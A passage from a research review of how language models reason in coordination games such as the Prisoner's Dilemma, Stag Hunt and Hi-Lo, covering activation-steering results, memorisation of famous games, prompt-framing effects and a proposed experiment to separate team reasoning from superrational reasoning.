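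The interventions are stronger evidence, though they were tested only on Llama-3-8B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos averaged the difference in the model's internal numbers between contrasting prompts and treated the result as a "cooperation" direction. They then shifted the internal numbers along or against that direction and measured the probability of each action.

| Game | Does the prompt name an equilibrium? | Effect of pushing along the "cooperation" direction |
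|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Cooperation rises from 39% to 97%; pushing the other way cuts it to below 1% |
| Stag Hunt | No | Hare becomes more likely |
| Battle of the Sexes | No | No gradual effect; a very strong push favours player B's option, but the model's text has broken down by then |

In a more precise version, they set the strength of this direction at a single point in one layer. Varying this strength moved the probability of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma smoothly from 0% to about 93%, and the model still wrote fluently.

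The Stag Hunt result shows why a preference for cooperation isn't the same as team reasoning. If the direction represented doing what is best for the pair, pushing along it should have made both Cooperate and Stag more likely, but it made Stag less likely. Caution could explain the shift toward Hare, the safer action in Stag Hunt, but not the shift toward Cooperate, the riskier action in the other game.

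It isn't clear what the direction represents. When the researchers repeated the procedure with fresh prompts, they got a direction almost unrelated to the first, and fixing its strength had little effect on the choice.

The prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma included the line "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal", where Pareto optimal means that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A model could follow either half of that hint. The prompts for Battle of the Sexes and the Stag Hunt had no such line, so differences between the games might come from the hint. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos checked this by deleting it from the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt. Llama-3-8B still almost never cooperated, two of the larger models still cooperated every time, and Qwen2.5-72B's cooperation rate fell only to 91%. The late surge inside Llama-3-8B also remained. The hint therefore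 doesn't explain the cooperation. They didn't test whether adding a hint to the other two games would change the results there.

### Recognising a famous game

The names of the actions did affect how often the models cooperated. When the researchers replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square, the three larger models' cooperation rates fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%. In six other Prisoner's Dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral labels, their rates ranged from 0% to 39%. Renaming the actions doesn't change the payoffs of any joint plan, so team reasoning wasn't what made these models cooperate.

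Llama-3-8B seems to have relied on the game's name. It cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt called the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, but about half the time when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a "Two-Player Decision Task". It had probably learned the standard answer to a famous problem but not how to derive it.

This memorisation objection also applies to the Stag Hunt. In this study's version, a hare-hunter always gets 3 and two stag-hunters get 4 each, so Stag is worth choosing only if the partner is at least 75% likely to choose it. All four models chose Stag, but they may have recalled that answer instead of working it out from the payoffs. The prompt named the game and called the actions Stag and Hare, and many texts explain that the hunters should go for the stag.

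The models did much worse on 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of them, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. A quarter of these games have only a mixed equilibrium, and no model came close to playing it. All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, which may well be better at solving unfamiliar games. But current models have also been trained on more game theory, so the objection still applies as models improve.

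Neutral labels only partly prevent a model from recognising a game. Affonso called the actions J and F, or similar letters, but kept the best-known Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A model could recognise the game from those numbers as easily as from its name.

### Changing what the prompt asks for

The obvious experiment is to ask a model "What should I do?" in some runs and "What should we do?" in others, and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for Hi-Lo or the Stag Hunt, though several studies come close.

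Aharon and colleagues gave models cooperative or greedy instructions in the Bargaining Table, a game where two players divide discs on a board. With gpt-oss-120B, the pair's combined total was about 62 points under the cooperative instruction, 61 with no special instruction and 59 under the greedy one. The totals varied more with the smaller gpt-oss-20B, at 48, 47 and 40 in the same order. The larger model may have inferred that grabbing discs doesn't benefit even a selfish player, because both players lose points on a disc they both claim. If so, it could do well in all three conditions without considering what is best for the pair.

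*The AI in the Mirror* varied whether models were told to put collective welfare or their own payoff first, and whether they were told that their partner was the same model. The largest effect of being told about the partner shrank from about four points out of 10 to 1.3 when the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and stopped asking for reasons. The game is also a poor test of team reasoning, because a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point contributed, so contributing requires a sacrifice, unlike choosing Hi or Stag with a trusted partner.

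Wording can have a much larger effect. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a life-or-death vote. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B survives only if enough people choose B. One version of the prompt began with the reader's own survival, while the other described what would happen to each group of voters. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% to the second, although the rules were essentially the same.

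Everyone survives if all choose A or all choose B, so B isn't clearly the best plan for the group, although Wang and Zhang treat it as the cooperative choice. Neither version asked the model to think as part of a group. The experiment shows how easily wording can change a model's choice, which makes it harder to interpret any single "we" prompt.

Competition between groups might also encourage a model to think as a member of its group. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) ran a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which groups of agents competed. Phi4 and Qwen3 cooperated notably more with members of their own group. This fits Bacharach's idea that the right frame can make players identify with a group, but self-interest could also explain it, because an individual can gain by cooperating in a repeated game.

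Telling a model to be selfish or cooperative may not have the intended effect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by different amounts. This changed how the five commercial models tested played, though it shouldn't affect a rational player. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. An experimenter who tried only one scale could easily misjudge the instructions' effect.

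### A design that could separate the accounts

In most experiments, researchers tell the model nothing about its partner or tell it that the partner is a copy. They would learn more by varying the chance that the partner is thinking about the game at all.

Two players each act for a different person, who keeps the points. For each player, a separate random draw decides whether a copy of the model or a simple program chooses. The program always plays Hare in the Stag Hunt and Lo in Hi-Lo. Each copy is told these rules and the odds, but not whether another copy or the program is choosing for the other player. The players play one round without exchanging messages.

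Take the example Stag Hunt, where payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict, and suppose each player has a 45% chance of being a copy.

- A team reasoner in Bacharach's sense compares plans for the copies. If copies choose Stag, the average payoff is 2.16, and if they choose Hare it is 2, so the team reasoner chooses Stag.
- A superrational player assumes that another copy will choose as it does. Stag then earns 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 and Hare earns 2, so it chooses Hare.
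- An individual who expects copies to choose Stag because it is payoff-dominant also gets 1.8 from Stag, but gets 2.45 from Hare and so chooses Hare.

If the chance of a copy rises to 60%, the superrational player switches to Stag, because it now expects 2.4 from Stag and 2 from Hare. The individual player still prefers Hare, from which it expects 2.6.

In Hi-Lo, the team reasoner makes the cautious choice, Lo. With a 45% chance of a copy, the average payoff is only 0.71 if copies choose Hi, because mismatches are so frequent, compared with 1 if they choose Lo. The superrational player also chooses Lo, which earns 1, while Hi earns 0.9. An individual who expects copies to choose Hi does better by choosing Hi, which earns 0.9, while Lo earns 0.55. A model that chooses Lo in Hi-Lo and Stag in the other game can't simply be choosing the option with the largest possible payoff.

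The last game is Schelling's task with three 10s and a 9, played with a partner who is certainly a copy. The accounts predict:

| Account | Stag Hunt, 45% copies | Stag Hunt, 60% copies | Hi-Lo, 45% copies | Three 10s and a 9 | Stag Hunt, partner certainly the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reasoning | Stag | Stag | Lo | 9 | Hare |
| Superrational reasoning | Hare | Stag | Lo | 9 | Hare |
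| Best reply, expecting copies to aim for the highest payoff | Hare | Hare | Hi | 10 | Hare |
| The same, but caring about the average payoff | Stag | Stag | Hi | 10 | Hare |
| Cognitive hierarchy with random step-0 players | Hare | Hare | Lo | 10 | Hare |
| Always going for the largest payoff | Stag | Stag | Hi | 10 | Stag |

Nash equilibrium has no row in the table because it doesn't always predict a single choice. With a 45% chance of a copy, Hare is the only equilibrium choice for self-interested copies in the Stag Hunt, but both Hi and Lo are equilibrium choices in Hi-Lo. A self-interested player who chose Stag in the first column would therefore go against both Nash equilibrium and risk dominance.

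To prevent models from recalling the game, the experimenter should use made-up names for the actions and shuffle the names and their order separately for each copy. Multiplying every payoff by seven and adding five would turn the Stag Hunt's 4, 3, 2 and 0 into 33, 26, 19 and 5 without changing any prediction in the table. The experimenter should also repeat the games with other multipliers, because models are sensitive to the size of payoffs. Another version should use the names Stag and Hare but swap them, so that the risky action with the best joint payoff is called Hare. A model that works from the payoffs will choose the same action as before under its new name, while a model that relies on recall will keep choosing "Stag".

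The experiment should also replace the copies with a different model that looks for the best joint plan, and tell the players about the change. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites research in which cooperation depended on whether models expected a partner to share their reasoning, not on whether the partner was the same model. With a 60% chance of meeting this partner, a team reasoner should still choose Stag. A superrational player can no longer assume that the partner will mirror its choice, so it should go back to Hare.

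The main runs should use a neutral prompt. Other runs could ask for the best result for the player, ask for the best result for the pair, or ask "What should we do?" If a model uses team reasoning only when asked "What should we do?", it has the ability but doesn't use it by default. The experimenter should also ask each model to calculate the average payoffs of the two plans, because 2.16 and 2 are so close that a model could choose differently because of an arithmetic mistake and seem to be following a different theory.

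Researchers could then return to the network's internals and look for a direction that represents team reasoning. If they find one, strengthening it when there is a 45% chance that the other player is a copy of the model should make the model more likely to choose Stag in the Stag Hunt and Lo in Hi-Lo.
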